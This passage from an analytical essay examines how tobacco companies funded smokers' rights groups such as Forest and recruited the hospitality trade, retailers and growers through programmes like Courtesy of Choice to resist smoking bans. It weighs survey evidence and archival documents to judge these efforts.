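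John Mallon of Forest Éireann, the Irish offshoot of the British group Forest, told a parliamentary committee in Dublin in February 2014 that he was there, "as a smoker myself", to give the consumer's perspective on plain cigarette packs. Forest Éireann's *Opening Statement* (2014) thanks the committee for recognizing the consumer as a legitimate stakeholder. Mallon named the three tobacco companies that supported Forest but gave no membership figure.

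It is much harder to show that this access changed laws. In 2015 Forest's director, Simon Clark, told a Scottish committee that a smoking ban across entire hospital sites would be "totally inhumane", and the final law covered only the area within 15 metres of hospital buildings. Forest's *Written evidence submission* to the British parliament on the Tobacco and Vapes Bill gives this as an example of its work, but hospitals may also have objected that a ban covering their car parks would be hard to enforce. The submission also lists measures that Britain adopted despite Forest's opposition, including the indoor smoking ban and plain packs. The bill, which bans tobacco sales to future generations, became law in 2026.

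Smith and Malone (2003) gave the groups more credit in a conference abstract, concluding that they "likely contributed" to delayed and weakened smoking restrictions even though most never became independent or self-sustaining. The evidence doesn't support a stronger claim, because the cigarette companies and their other allies were usually lobbying for the same outcome.

### Who paid Forest, and whether that settles the matter

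In January 2000 Clark told a House of Commons committee that tobacco companies provided 96% of Forest's £250,000 budget. That left about £10,000 from everyone else, including the millions of smokers it spoke for. In 2012 the companies still provided about £330,000 of its £346,000 income, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Forest*.

Forest's income also rose when the industry needed its help. Forest received £175,000 in 2010, the year the government said it would consider plain packaging. It received £237,000 in 2011 and nearly double the 2010 figure in 2012, when the government held its consultation. Forest then ran a campaign called Hands Off Our Packs and announced that 235,000 people had signed against the proposal. Critics have questioned whether the signatures were genuine, and in any case signing a petition is a much smaller commitment than paying a subscription.

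Forest has never denied that most of its money comes from tobacco companies. It argues that they don't control it, because they neither appoint its staff nor formally direct its work. In 2001 it campaigned against Customs and Excise, the British tax authority, and lost one company's funding as a result. Forest cites this as evidence of independence, and it is right that a group that only spoke for the companies would not have caused such a dispute. But losing a donor would have mattered much less to an organization with a paying membership.

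The manufacturers had discussed this privately twenty years earlier. Minutes of an August 1981 meeting record that they agreed Forest needed considerable independence, which would "ultimately be controlled by the industry's funding", and that it should not move beyond smoking without their consent. The minutes are direct evidence of what the manufacturers intended just after they rescued the group, but they do not establish how closely the manufacturers supervised Clark decades later.

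The tobacco companies may not have needed to supervise anyone closely. Eyres came from the Freedom Association, a right-wing pressure group, and his successor, Chris Tame, had worked for the free-market Adam Smith Institute. People with these backgrounds would probably have opposed smoking bans in any job. The companies gave a salary and a press office to people who already shared their position, much as Reynolds had searched its customer lists for smokers who already agreed with it.

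*Four Types of Killjoy*, from the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), offers a more general defence. It criticizes tobacco research for telling a story of heroes and villains where there are often loose coalitions around particular issues. The IEA is hardly neutral, since it has its own history of links with the tobacco industry and its former general director, Lord Harris, chaired Forest for almost two decades. Still, the idea of a loose coalition fits Eyres and Tame better than the word "puppet" does.

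Researchers have not proved that the tobacco industry funded FORCES (Fight Ordinances and Restrictions to Control and Eliminate Smoking), which makes it harder to assume that smokers' rights groups always have corporate funding. The lack of a payment record doesn't rule out a payment, but the archives contain so much about the companies' dealings with Forest and the American groups that a large, regular subsidy to FORCES would probably have left some trace.

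Some smokers certainly had sincere objections on principle. Marks described a group of commuters on the London to Brighton line who had for years taken over a non-smoking buffet car. They resisted when the railway stopped them, at the risk of a fine, and several faced prosecution. Forest took up their cause, though they numbered only 60 on a busy line. At Forest's office Marks also met Judith Hatton, a 78-year-old who had smoked for half a century and spent two days a week filing medical reports, most of which she did not believe.

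Clark (2010) made the same complaint about his opponents' funding, objecting that pressure groups and public bodies used taxpayers' money to lobby the government in support of its own policies. He has a point, because a consultation can misrepresent public opinion if one side has paid organizers, whoever pays them. But health campaigners could argue that second-hand smoke caused disease without claiming to represent smokers. Forest did claim to represent them, so it is fair to test that claim against what smokers thought.

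### Smokers' opinions before and after a ban

Ireland banned smoking in indoor workplaces, including pubs and restaurants, in March 2004. For *Reductions in tobacco smoke pollution and increases in support for smoke-free public places* (2006), Fong, Hyland and colleagues surveyed smokers there before and after the ban and compared them with smokers in the United Kingdom, which did not yet have such a law. The researchers worked in tobacco control but were independent of the cigarette companies.

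| Irish smokers who supported a total ban in | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Workplaces | 43% | 67% |
| Restaurants | 45% | 77% |
| Pubs and bars | 13% | 46% |

Before the law, a lobbyist could have correctly said that a large majority of Irish smokers opposed a total ban in pubs and a narrow majority opposed one in restaurants. A year later, most smokers supported bans in workplaces and restaurants, and support for a ban in pubs had more than tripled. Some smokers may have come to accept a rule they could not change, and others had probably expected the ban to be worse than it was. Either way, their earlier opposition was not firm enough to sustain a campaign for repeal.

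Smokers' answers also depended on the question. After Ireland's smoke-free law took effect, 83% of smokers there called it a good or very good thing, but fewer than half supported a total ban in pubs, which the law imposed. Many seem to have approved of the law as a whole while wanting an exception for pubs.

Italian smokers may have had a similar preference. The 72.2% who wanted "more state regulation" did not necessarily want a total ban, because the phrase could also mean separate sections. But most Italian smokers disagreed with a group that opposed further restrictions.

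In 2016 the smokers' group Forest paid for a study of more than 600 "confirmed smokers" by the Centre for Substance Use Research in Glasgow. In the survey, 91% felt that the government treated them unfairly, 77% expected to smoke for many years, and only 5% could foresee stopping soon. The sample is useful for learning what committed smokers think, but it is a poor guide to smokers in general, because those trying to quit are unlikely to call themselves confirmed smokers.

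Forest's polls of the general public had a different weakness in that they asked leading questions. In January 2025 it asked 2,009 British adults whether people who may drive, join the army, buy alcohol and vote at 18 should also be allowed to buy tobacco at that age, and 60% agreed. Anyone who said no after hearing that list would seem inconsistent.

Forest also opened a Brussels office, Forest EU, in 2017. In its manifesto, printed in Tobacco Reporter's *Smokers are citizens* (2017), Forest EU counted smokers as 26% of the European Union's population and told governments to stop treating them "like second-class citizens". Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, found no links between Forest EU and the consumers it claimed to represent, in *Big tobacco and right wing US billionaires funding anti regulation hardliners* (2017). Forest EU later answered this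 kind of criticism by citing a survey that it said showed its positions were "representative of those held by smokers in Europe", according to Tobacco Reporter's *Little faith in plain packs*.

Forest EU's director, in Comment Central's *Europeans say enough is enough on tobacco control*, cites a poll in which 56% of Europeans surveyed thought restrictions on tobacco had gone far enough. A poll can in principle show that an organization's views are common among people who never joined it, but this one falls short of that because someone content with an existing smoking ban could give the same answer. Even smokers who share Forest EU's opinions cannot dismiss its director or change its policy.

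### Why so few smokers joined

Smith and Malone attribute the weak recruitment to a conflict between two images of the smoker. For decades, cigarette advertising had portrayed smokers as independent and self-assured, but smokers' rights groups asked them to present themselves as victims of discrimination. Smokers who had absorbed the first image would not find the second attractive, and the companies could not promote it too loudly without damaging the image that sold cigarettes. Hen-Ry avoided the victim's role by portraying smokers as considerate, but considerate smokers have to admit that their smoke bothers other people.

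One simpler explanation is that most smokers wanted to quit, and people who regret a habit have little reason to campaign for it. Many also supported restrictions, and others did not think smoking gave them common interests with strangers. Even in Forest's sample of confirmed smokers, only 35% considered smoking part of their identity, while 91% felt unfairly treated. Almost all committed smokers could therefore share a grievance while most of them lacked the sense of belonging that a movement needs. In their 2003 abstract, Smith and Malone also blame the companies for wanting both spontaneous local activity and control over it.

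The Italian survey allows a rough check on whether smokers refused to join because they supported restrictions. Even if every smoker who was willing to join came from the 27.8% who did not ask for more regulation, only about 6% of that group would have joined. Support for restrictions can therefore explain many of the refusals, but something else must have kept the other 94% of that group away.

A company with a large mailing list could have tested why smokers stayed away. It could have asked 30,000 of them whether they wanted to quit and whether they supported restrictions, then divided them at random into thirds and sent each third a different invitation. The first letter would describe smokers as a persecuted minority, the second would describe them as considerate customers who wanted a fair arrangement, and the third would offer members a discount at local shops. If the victim image kept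 smokers from joining, the second letter should recruit more of them than the first, even among those who opposed restrictions and had no wish to quit. If the obstacle was regret about smoking, those who wanted to quit should ignore all three letters. A large response to the discount would suggest that people had stayed away mainly because they gained nothing by joining.

Nicotine users who did organize provide a less controlled comparison. *Global survey of consumer organizations advocating for safer nicotine products* covers groups that defend vaping and similar products, many of which made "rights" central to descriptions of their work. Talk of rights and unfair regulation evidently does not repel every nicotine user. These groups promote products they consider safer than cigarettes, so their supporters can defend what they use without the embarrassment that many smokers felt. This favours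 regret over the victim image as an explanation, but only weakly, because a survey of existing groups cannot show what share of vapers ever joined one.

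## Company records: the accommodation programme and the hospitality trade

In June 1987 Philip Morris gathered managers, lawyers and consultants at a resort on Hilton Head Island to work on the problem of second-hand smoke. Guy Smith, the vice president in charge, told them the purpose was to "find a solution". They called the exercise Operation Downunder, after the company's Australian vice chairman, Bill Murray. The notes quoted in SourceWatch's *Operation Downunder* suggest that the participants were gloomy. They agreed that they could not call second-hand smoke safe, and the lawyer John Rupp described the industry's position as "in deep shit". Gary Auxier, later vice president of the National Smokers Alliance, attended on behalf of Burson-Marsteller.

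The group listed 116 ideas, including "spontaneous" protests that the company would organize. Its presentation to senior management, excerpted in SourceWatch's *Project Down Under*, recommended an "NRA Strategy", named after the gun lobby, against people "who are trying to put us out of business". The milder idea of accommodation lasted longer. The industry would ask for laws that made businesses provide for both smokers and non-smokers, instead of fighting every restriction.

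### Why the Tobacco Institute objected

Philip Morris took the Downunder plan to the Tobacco Institute, whose staff had spent years fighting bills that required separate smoking sections. The plan called for the industry to support such sections, describe smoke as an annoyance, and leave the argument about health to scientists.

In *Memo from Peter Sparber to Samuel D Chilcote, Jr* (1987), Sparber, who managed public issues for the Institute, judged "equal accommodation" legislation to be too much of a compromise. SourceWatch quotes him as warning that it would give the industry's opponents "what they have been unable to achieve for themselves". He also doubted that offering employers help with separate sections was wise. In his experience, managers were relieved once they had settled the question of smoking, and companies that reopened it tended to adopt tougher rules.

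In January 1988 the Institute's executive committee approved the concept and asked for a detailed review. *Overview of Operation Downunder* (1988) set out the plan's benefits and risks for the reviewers, along with a survey on second-hand smoke. The reviewers were not persuaded, and in *Operation Downunder*, Mozingo, Lewis and Kloepfer (1988) wanted more research before anyone carried out the plan. Mozingo asked whether reporters would believe the industry had become more reasonable or ridicule the change as a way to avoid questions about health.

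Kloepfer and Sparber (1988), in *Comments and Recommendations Related to Downunder*, conceded that separating smokers might also alienate the Institute's labour allies. The Institute considered organized labour its greatest ally on indoor air. The sheet metal workers' union, whose members install air ducts, had joined ventilation contractors in a body that promoted better ventilation. Kloepfer and Sparber may have been thinking of this work, which Mozingo feared separate sections would make "moot".

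The companies met in early March. Chilcote (1988), in *Results of the Industry Meeting on Downunder*, reported that most people there opposed supporting separate sections, and he asked for other plans. Sparber soon suggested a coalition of truckers, service workers and restaurant groups that would sponsor research portraying people who overreacted to smoke as antisocial.

Philip Morris went ahead without the Institute in 1989. The two largely agreed about public opinion. Sparber himself noted that 68% of adults already thought second-hand smoke was "probably harmful" two years before the Surgeon General's 1986 report. But the Institute still expected to win most of its fights, while Philip Morris expected bans if the industry offered no alternative. Philip Morris could concede smoking sections because they reduced its sales far less than bans did.

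### Pittsburgh, 1989

Philip Morris tested the idea in Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, which had just restricted smoking in public places. Before the launch in June 1989, its staff met restaurant owners, hotels and taxi firms one at a time to recruit them.

Participating businesses put a sign on the door that looked like a yin-yang symbol, half red and half green, with a lit cigarette in the green half and the words "Smokers and Non-Smokers Welcome". The company called it "The New Sign of the Times" and offered it as an alternative to the no-smoking sign, which the new law required in certain areas. The company also bought 50 billboards and advertised in almost every local publication to promote the idea and the businesses that had joined.

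About 100 restaurants took part, and the campaign cost $2–4 million, or $20,000–$40,000 per restaurant, though most of the money presumably went on advertising. Philip Morris could have found allies among Pittsburgh's restaurant owners for less, so it probably had other aims too.

One early analysis concluded that the company wanted to confuse businesses about the new law. The company's internal papers suggest it was more likely testing the message for use elsewhere, but a sign that competed with the official one could have served both purposes. Guy Smith was delighted with the reaction. He wrote that people in Pittsburgh found the campaign reasonable and calm, and that it had health campaigners "all tied up in their underwear because it is so difficult to criticize".

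He had a point, because a campaigner who attacked a sign welcoming everybody risked looking intolerant, and explaining the health objection takes longer than reading the sign. Philip Morris surveyed the city afterwards and reported "overwhelming acceptance" from businesses and the public. But the company was evaluating its own campaign, and people's acceptance of a slogan about courtesy is weak evidence that they would oppose a ban.

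The company then took the programme to other American cities and to Europe. SourceWatch's *Accommodation Program* dates the programme's start to 1994, which is probably when a later national promotion began. By then Philip Morris was supplying restaurants with free signs and table cards and sending staff to trade shows.

### Customers, owners and the missing employees

The programme's message was that smokers and non-smokers could get along if a business made room for both, that bans would cost the business money, and that good ventilation would remove the smoke so that everyone could share the premises.

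None of this dealt with employees. Courtesy between customers does not protect a waiter from smoke when his manager assigns him to the smoking section. Discussing waiters would have turned a question of manners into one of workplace safety, where employers have legal duties.

Unlike Philip Morris, the California Restaurant Association supported a state law to make all restaurants and bars smoke-free, largely because it feared that workers exposed to smoke would sue their employers. Later Philip Morris material mentioned staff, but only in terms of comfort. In 2002 the website of its Options ventilation programme offered owners a "more comfortable environment for customers and employees".

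### An ally with different interests

A 1995 Philip Morris report called the hospitality industry "our greatest potential ally" but "not necessarily a natural partner". Most hotels and restaurants did not sell Philip Morris cigarettes, and the company had no strong business connection with them.

The two trades could also lose different things from a smoking ban. If a restaurant's smokers keep coming and spend as much as before, but each smokes two fewer cigarettes over dinner, Philip Morris loses sales and the restaurant loses nothing. The owner shares the company's interest only if smokers stay away, leave earlier or order less. The claim that bans reduced revenue gave restaurant owners a financial reason to oppose them, so it mattered more to the alliance than arguments about harmony or ventilation.

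Free signs also gave Philip Morris's staff a reason to visit owners. According to the 1995 report, the programme was a "link" to the trade that the company needed to keep smoking legal in restaurants, hotels, bowling centres and shopping malls. An owner who accepted a sign had met someone from the company, and might take its call when a council proposed a ban.

In the United States the tobacco industry eventually funded and worked with more than 65 hospitality groups, from the National Restaurant Association to state tavern associations. The total therefore includes both large organizations that could have managed without tobacco money and small ones that depended on it.

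Where established groups would not help, the industry set up others. A public relations firm had created the Beverly Hills Restaurant Association for it in 1987. The California Restaurant Association opposed the industry, so the industry created the California Business and Restaurant Alliance, the Sacramento Restaurant and Merchant Association and the California Tavern Association. In New York it funded a small group with little influence, the Empire State Restaurant & Tavern Association, which also used names such as the Manhattan Tavern and Restaurant Association. A legislator who heard from several of these groups might not have realized that they were the same people.

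### White papers in Europe

In Europe, Philip Morris began with an existing law, a 1987 Belgian decree that required restaurants to install ventilation and create smoking sections. The government did not run a campaign to explain how to comply. Philip Morris ran its own and used it to promote courtesy and ventilation. It then worked with the Belgian manufacturers' association to help draft a 1993 decree on smoking at work. That decree based its rules on "mutual tolerance, respect of individual liberties, and courtesy", and required employers to take technical measures, such as ventilation, only "if necessary".

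The company reached other countries through international trade associations. International HORECA represented national associations of hotels, restaurants and cafés. In 1989 it warned members in its newsletter that smoking restrictions caused conflict with customers and often reduced revenue. Later that year HORECA launched "Preserve Our Traditions", a campaign that Philip Morris had developed and that used the Pittsburgh symbol. Members received a letter from HORECA's president and general secretary, advice on keeping ventilation systems clean, and a model customer survey. Owners could use the survey to collect evidence from their own customers, which a local politician might trust more than figures from a cigarette company.

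In 1993 HOTREC, which lobbied the European Community for 12 national associations, was preparing a White Book stating its members' positions. HOTREC had not yet expressed an opinion on smoking in public places. Philip Morris contributed to the cost and planned for the smoking section to include studies "proving" that restrictions raised managers' costs. HOTREC's secretary general welcomed the help, but the members did not want a public association with a tobacco company. They asked for support under the name of Kraft Jacobs Suchard, Philip Morris's European food business, or at least for discretion. Philip Morris did not object to staying in the background, since HOTREC was more useful if it looked independent.

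The International Hotel Association (IHA) had members in 145 countries and consultative status with the United Nations. In the outline of its 1993 White Paper, someone had noted "Philip Morris involvement" beside a heading on smoking. Philip Morris hoped that the smoking section would set the tone for later IHA papers and that national associations would copy it.

| Association | Philip Morris's payments | What they covered |
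|---|---|---|
| International HORECA | $200,000 in 1994 | Magazine, teaching materials for managers, two campaigns and membership dues |
| HOTREC | $20,000 for the 1993 White Book | Printing, distribution and promotion |
| International Hotel Association | $270,000, around 1994 | $160,000 for a pilot project with Hyatt, $60,000 for membership and a further payment of $50,000 |

These payments total $490,000, less than a quarter of the lowest estimate for Pittsburgh. For that money, the company got its arguments into the publications of three associations whose members covered much of the world's hotel and restaurant trade. The cost was low partly because the associations already had newsletters, conferences and contacts with officials. In 1996 Philip Morris also planned to help create national associations in countries that had none and have them join HORECA.

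### How Courtesy of Choice worked

Philip Morris used the connection with the IHA to take its accommodation programme worldwide under the name Courtesy of Choice. It tested the materials at the Langham Hilton in London in August and September 1994, and the IHA introduced the programme at its congress in Sydney that October. Mary Pottorff, who managed it for Philip Morris, called the launch a success because "the program is being treated as a hospitality initiative, not a tobacco program!"

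Philip Morris controlled the programme, although the hotel association lent its name to it. Schneider, Sebrié and Fernández (2011) found in *The so-called "Spanish model"* that the company's Worldwide Regulatory Affairs department funded, planned and oversaw the programme. Spring O'Brien, a New York public relations agency, coordinated it, and agencies in each country ran it from day to day.

Under plans for Argentina in 1995, an agency would begin with five hotels and five restaurants, in cooperation with the national hospitality federation. A ventilation expert would inspect each place and recommend where to put the smoking and non-smoking areas. The agency would train the staff, answer owners' questions by telephone, send a newsletter to businesses that might join, and give a "Courtesy Award" every two months. It also planned a cocktail party for the mayor of Buenos Aires, councillors,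 candidates and the press. Researchers do not know how much of this took place.

The programme gave owners free advice on a real problem, since customers did complain about smoke. Philip Morris, in turn, could use each participating business as an example to show legislators who were considering a ban. The company chose some locations for this purpose. Schneider and colleagues list restaurants in the Belgian and Dutch parliaments, the Council of Europe, the European Court of Human Rights and the European Parliament in Strasbourg, where members could see the programme in operation when they ate lunch.

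Between 1995 and 1999 the programme grew from 460 sites in 9 countries to 8,357 sites in 47 countries, and its annual cost rose from about $1 million to $15 million. The average cost per site fell from roughly $2,200 to $1,800 a year, far below what Philip Morris had spent per restaurant in Pittsburgh. These figures measure participation rather than political activity, since a hotel could display the symbol without speaking to a politician.

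By then the programme had branches for different kinds of premises. Courtesy of Choice relied on separate areas, which small cafés had no room for. Philip Morris therefore added "Traditional Hospitality" for small bars and restaurants, where customers shared a single ventilated room, and "A Smoking Place" for lounges in airports and other large buildings. Lawmakers in Spain and parts of Latin America later adopted rules resembling these designs.

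British American Tobacco helped pay for Courtesy of Choice in some countries and used similar methods elsewhere. In China it promoted air filtration and trained hospitality groups to support self-regulation, according to *"Efforts to Reprioritise the Agenda" in China*. The company's staff described accommodation as a "route to avoid smoking bans".

### Red light, green light

Philip Morris also wanted accommodation written into law. Its European plan for 1994–1996 called for "pre-emptive national legislation and/or voluntary measures", which the hotel and restaurant associations would promote.

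"Red light, green light" laws were a local version of accommodation proposed to American councils. Typically a restaurant owner proposed one when residents were asking for a complete ban. Each business would post a sign outside to say whether it allowed smoking, and the law would set only minimal restrictions on smoking inside. This appealed to councils under pressure from both sides, because they could pass a smoking law without requiring any restaurant to ban smoking. The signs would give customers useful information, but not staff who already worked where smoking was allowed.

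Britain adopted a similar scheme nationally in 1999. Under the Public Places Charter, which the government promoted with the hospitality trade, a pub had to write a smoking policy and post a sign showing whether it allowed smoking everywhere, only in ventilated areas, or nowhere. Few pubs complied, but the charter was still official policy in late 2003.

### Selling ventilation

The industry was already promoting ventilation before Downunder. In 1986 the Tobacco Institute hired Gray Robertson, head of a small company that inspected air-conditioning systems, to argue that badly ventilated "sick" buildings were a bigger problem than tobacco smoke. Sparber said Robertson toured 34 media markets in one year and gave more than 320 interviews. Robertson told Philip Morris that no reporter had discovered who was paying for the tour. His company, renamed Healthy Buildings International, later inspected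 hotels and restaurants for Courtesy of Choice.

Robertson talked mostly about the problem, and Philip Morris also wanted experts who could sell a solution. In 1990 Matt Winokur, one of its managers, proposed creating an "industry" of ventilation consultants. That year the company gave James Woods, a professor at Virginia Polytechnic Institute, $1 million to compare ordinary ventilation with a system that released air slowly through the floor and filtered it. An industry assessment concluded that so much nicotine would remain in the air that smoking indoors "may not be possible". In 1991 Philip Morris and Burson-Marsteller nevertheless announced, without mentioning nicotine, that the system cut airborne material from smoke to a tenth of the usual level.

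From 1993 the company also employed the Chelsea Group, whose head, George Benda, advised hospitality businesses and testified against local smoking bans. Around 1997 the company extended the effort to airports, malls, bowling alleys and casinos. The plan described in SourceWatch's *Places Program* had teams led by "state captains" visiting the operators of influential venues, offering incentives to install new systems and "proactively selling ventilation solutions".

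The industry was less keen on laws that required owners to buy the most effective equipment. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* reports that the Tobacco Institute, in its 1991 research plan, aimed to encourage a federal ventilation standard but discourage one that required separate ventilation for smoking areas. R.J. Reynolds fought such a requirement in Arlington the same year. An owner who had to choose between buying a separate system and banning smoking might well ban smoking.

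### Why an owner with new equipment might oppose a ban

A business owner who has paid for ventilation has an extra reason to oppose a smoking ban. The Black Dog Pub in Toronto had a system that drew air from the non-smoking area through the smoking area and then blew it outside. A business could lease such a system for $20,000 over five years, plus higher energy bills. If the city banned smoking two years into the lease, the owner would still owe $12,000 for equipment that had lost most of its purpose.

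Before he signed the lease, this owner might have accepted a ban if he expected his customers to stay. Now he has $12,000 of payments that will do him little good if the ban passes, whatever his customers do. He can therefore complain of a definite loss, whereas the revenue argument depended on a prediction that might be wrong.

Probably few American owners were in this position. Philip Morris sometimes paid for the equipment, and an owner who received it free had less to lose. In 1988 its staff hoped that smoke ventilation would become a "self-sustaining commercial niche", which equipment companies would promote for their own profit. In 1999 they were still complaining that the ventilation trade did not see accommodation as a business opportunity. If equipment makers saw little demand, few restaurants can have been buying from them.

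### What the companies knew about ventilation and health

The Surgeon General's 1986 report concluded that separating smokers from non-smokers in the same air space could reduce exposure but not eliminate it. The tobacco companies worded their public claims carefully, saying that a good system kept smoke from drifting into the non-smoking section and reduced what people could see and smell. The Options website stated that the programme did not "purport to address health effects". Industry research had found that people who cannot see or smell smoke do not feel exposed to it, so a system could satisfy customers without making the air safe.

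The study of the Black Dog Pub shows how measurements could support such claims while leaving out employees' exposure. Roger Jenkins, a chemist with a long history of tobacco industry funding, and his colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the pub's non-smoking area and the dining areas of three smoke-free venues. They also measured fine particles in the smoking section but did not report the level in their paper. James Repace later found an average of 199 micrograms per cubic metre there, compared with 22 outdoors.

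Both results may be correct. The system may have protected customers in the non-smoking section fairly well, but anyone serving the smokers still breathed air with nine times as many particles as the air in the street. The Hotel Association of Canada, which sponsored the Jenkins study, received money from the tobacco industry's Courtesy of Choice programme.

The American Society of Heating, Refrigerating and Air-Conditioning Engineers (ASHRAE) sets ventilation standards. Tobacco companies lobbied it for years to allow for smoking, but its 1999 standard assumed that nobody was smoking, although a drafting error left out bars and casinos. ASHRAE later took the position that the only way to avoid health effects from smoke indoors is to ban smoking in and near buildings. It renewed that position in 2023, according to *Ventilation Does Not Protect Nonsmokers*, a page from a campaign group. ASHRAE's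 members design and sell ventilation systems, so they would have gained from the opposite conclusion.

### Whether the trade was only a mouthpiece

The warning that organized restaurant associations speak for the tobacco industry is fair for the groups the industry created. To judge whether it also applies to associations with their own members, it helps to look at places where Philip Morris was less involved, and at parts of the trade that were unconcerned until the company arrived.

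Germany is a partial test of whether the accommodation programme explains the hospitality trade's opposition to smoking bans. Philip Morris had planned a hotel pilot there in 1994, but Schneider and colleagues found that it decided not to run its programmes in the country because it did not want to alienate a well-organized industry association. When German states began to ban smoking in 2007 and 2008, the hotel and restaurant association still campaigned alongside tobacco lobbyists for exemptions for small bars. The association was therefore hardly free of the tobacco industry's influence, but Courtesy of Choice cannot explain its position.

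Interviews from New South Wales, Australia, also suggest that owners had worries and political influence of their own. In *Political dynamics promoting the incremental regulation of secondhand smoke*, an advocate of smoking bans recalled hotels that "just kept saying 'Look, we'll go broke'". Pub and club owners were often prominent local people whom politicians did not want to offend. Most of those interviewed also thought the trade's donations to political parties mattered, though two political advisers denied this.

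A restaurant association representative, however, supported workplace smoking bans and was frustrated by the influence of the pubs and clubs. People go to a restaurant mainly to eat, whereas a pub may depend on regulars who smoke while they drink, so restaurants and pubs seem to have disagreed because they expected to lose different amounts. If the trade had simply been repeating the tobacco companies' arguments, both should have taken the same position. The tobacco industry was also active in New South Wales and may have encouraged the pubs' fears, but it did not persuade the restaurants.

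American casinos fit the mouthpiece theory better. In February 1998 a Philip Morris analysis found that the gambling industry did not feel threatened by the proposed federal restrictions on smoking at work, and that the American Gaming Association had no formal position. Mayada Logue, a Philip Morris analyst, had already begun briefing casino executives on ventilation standards. One of them, the director of public affairs at Mirage Resorts, became involved only after Logue introduced her to the subject, and later chaired the association's legislative committee. By April 1999 a Philip Morris consultant was reporting that indoor air had become a very high priority for the gambling industry.

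The consultant had an interest in saying so, but the order of events still matters. For most restaurant associations, the records show that Philip Morris paid them and that they opposed bans, but not what they thought before they were paid. Someone could compare the dates of the first payments to the 65 American groups with the dates of their first statements against smoking bans, then look for similar statements from associations that never took tobacco money. If the unpaid associations were just as hostile to bans, the payments probably made existing opposition louder but created little of it.

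In 1999, Philip Morris staff wrote that hotel associations, engineers, equipment makers and owners would all be acting in their "economic self-interest", which they considered a sound basis for a long partnership. The company was still careful about who appeared in public. In January 2000 it gave $250,000 to the Hospitality Coalition on Indoor Air Quality, which had 13 member organizations. When the coalition was preparing for a restaurant trade show the following year, an adviser at Burson-Marsteller suggested that "less is more" for visible Philip Morris involvement.

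## Company records: retailers, growers and general business coalitions

Tobacco companies organized tobacco farmers and corner shops, which needed less convincing than restaurant owners because they earn less when people smoke less. The companies also recruited businesses and associations with no link to tobacco, by warning that similar rules would reach their products or by appealing to a general dislike of regulation.

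### Growers and shopkeepers

Allied Forces was R.J. Reynolds's network of growers and other supporters in the tobacco trade. The company recruited growers by telephone in December 1990. Growers gathered for a seminar in Greenville, North Carolina, the following February, and Ogburn reported that virtually all of them had already joined or did so that week. Forest's appeal to British retailers had failed almost completely, but the Greenville growers were defending their own crop and had good reason to stay on friendly terms with a company that bought tobacco.

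Growers also had allies in local government. Virginia's counties asked the state for the power to tax cigarettes at up to 6 cents a pack. Reynolds had mobilized leaders of the state's tobacco markets against the idea the previous autumn, and the Virginia Tobacco Growers Association worked with the Halifax County Board of Supervisors to defeat it. A legislative committee rejected the bill. The head of the counties' league then apologized to the Halifax chairman and promised that the next request would leave out commodities such as tobacco.

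Growers have this kind of influence only where tobacco grows, but every legislator has shops in his district. The companies usually reached shops through the shops' trade associations. In Massachusetts, for example, the New England Convenience Store Association received $12,500 for promoting "It's the Law", a Tobacco Institute programme meant to head off stricter rules on sales to minors. Petrol stations also sell a lot of cigarettes, and according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Deadly Alliance* (2016), Altria and Reynolds worked with North Dakota's petroleum marketers to defeat a tobacco tax on that year's ballot.

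The associations deny that tobacco companies prompted them to oppose tobacco taxes. In an article by Kress, two of their representatives said they oppose the taxes because shops' livelihoods are at stake. This is plausible, since an effective tax reduces cigarette sales. Tobacco companies can still amplify the opposition by supplying shops with lobbying materials and money, as the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Deadly Alliance* (2023) says they do.

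Shops also gave the companies a way to reach smokers. Between 2020 and 2022, when many American states and cities proposed bans on flavoured tobacco, Philip Morris USA and Reynolds put up signs in shops urging customers to object, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Shaping Retail*. Reynolds now runs a website, Own It Voice It, which Reynolds American's *Advocacy* describes as an easy way for tobacco consumers and retailers to contact legislators.

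### 85,513 answers to the European Commission

In September 2010 the European Commission asked the public about revising European Union rules on tobacco products. The options included picture warnings, plain packs and a ban on displaying cigarettes in shops. Such consultations usually draw 50 to 500 responses, according to the World Health Organization's page *Using front groups*. The Commission's *Report on the public consultation on the possible revision* (2011) counted 85,513 responses to this one, which closed in December.

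About 96% of the responses came from people who described themselves as citizens, a claim the Commission could not check. The Commission attributed much of the volume to campaigns in several countries, and singled out one by a group representing more than three-quarters of Italy's tobacconists. Campaigners had set up a free telephone hotline and websites with instructions, and had posted YouTube videos.

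Commission staff then looked for copied answers. They counted a written comment as a duplicate if it appeared in at least six responses, was longer than three words, and did not simply repeat the consultation document. They found 46,792 duplicates, equal to 57% of citizens' responses.

| Country | Responses | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 31,336 | 99% |
| Poland | 23,711 | 0.3% |
| United Kingdom | 7,355 | 95% |
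| Germany | 7,097 | 4% |
| Spain | 6,627 | 5% |
| Other countries | 9,387 | not given |

The Italian total is close to the number of tobacconists, over 30,000, who later submitted personal signatures, so most of the Italian responses may have come from shopkeepers rather than their customers. If so, nearly all of those shopkeepers answered as citizens, because industry, government and campaign groups together sent only 3,396 responses from all countries. Tobacconists are citizens, but anyone who saw only the headline figure would have assumed the responses came from members of the public with no business at stake.

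Poland is harder to interpret. The low share of duplicates suggests that people answered individually, but the test covered only written comments. It would have missed a campaign that told supporters which boxes to tick and to leave the comment space blank. In any case, copying does not account for the whole response, because removing the duplicates still leaves about 35,000 citizens' responses, some 70 times the top of the usual range.

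WHO blames the tobacco industry for mobilizing retailers' and smokers' groups, often with sample answers that people could send by clicking a link. It says the flood of responses delayed the Commission's work. The Commission's report confirms that retailers were involved in the mobilization but does not say that tobacco companies ran the Italian campaign. Tobacconists had their own reasons to oppose a display ban. Health groups also used ready-made answers. The Association of European Cancer Leagues sent its members a suggested response to every question and ranked the points to stress. Identical wording is therefore evidence that someone organized the responses, but it doesn't show who.

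The European Commission did not treat the count as a vote. It noted that a random-sample survey of Europeans, published in May 2010, had found considerably more support for every proposed change than the consultation had, probably because the consultation attracted people who expected the rules to affect them directly. The tobacconists' willingness to act therefore did not show that the public agreed with them.

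### Warning the food industry

Unlike shops that sold cigarettes, food companies had no obvious reason to care about tobacco laws. In 1996 Massachusetts required cigarette makers to disclose the ingredients of each brand, and Philip Morris hired a public relations firm, Chayet Communications, to recruit other industries to oppose the law.

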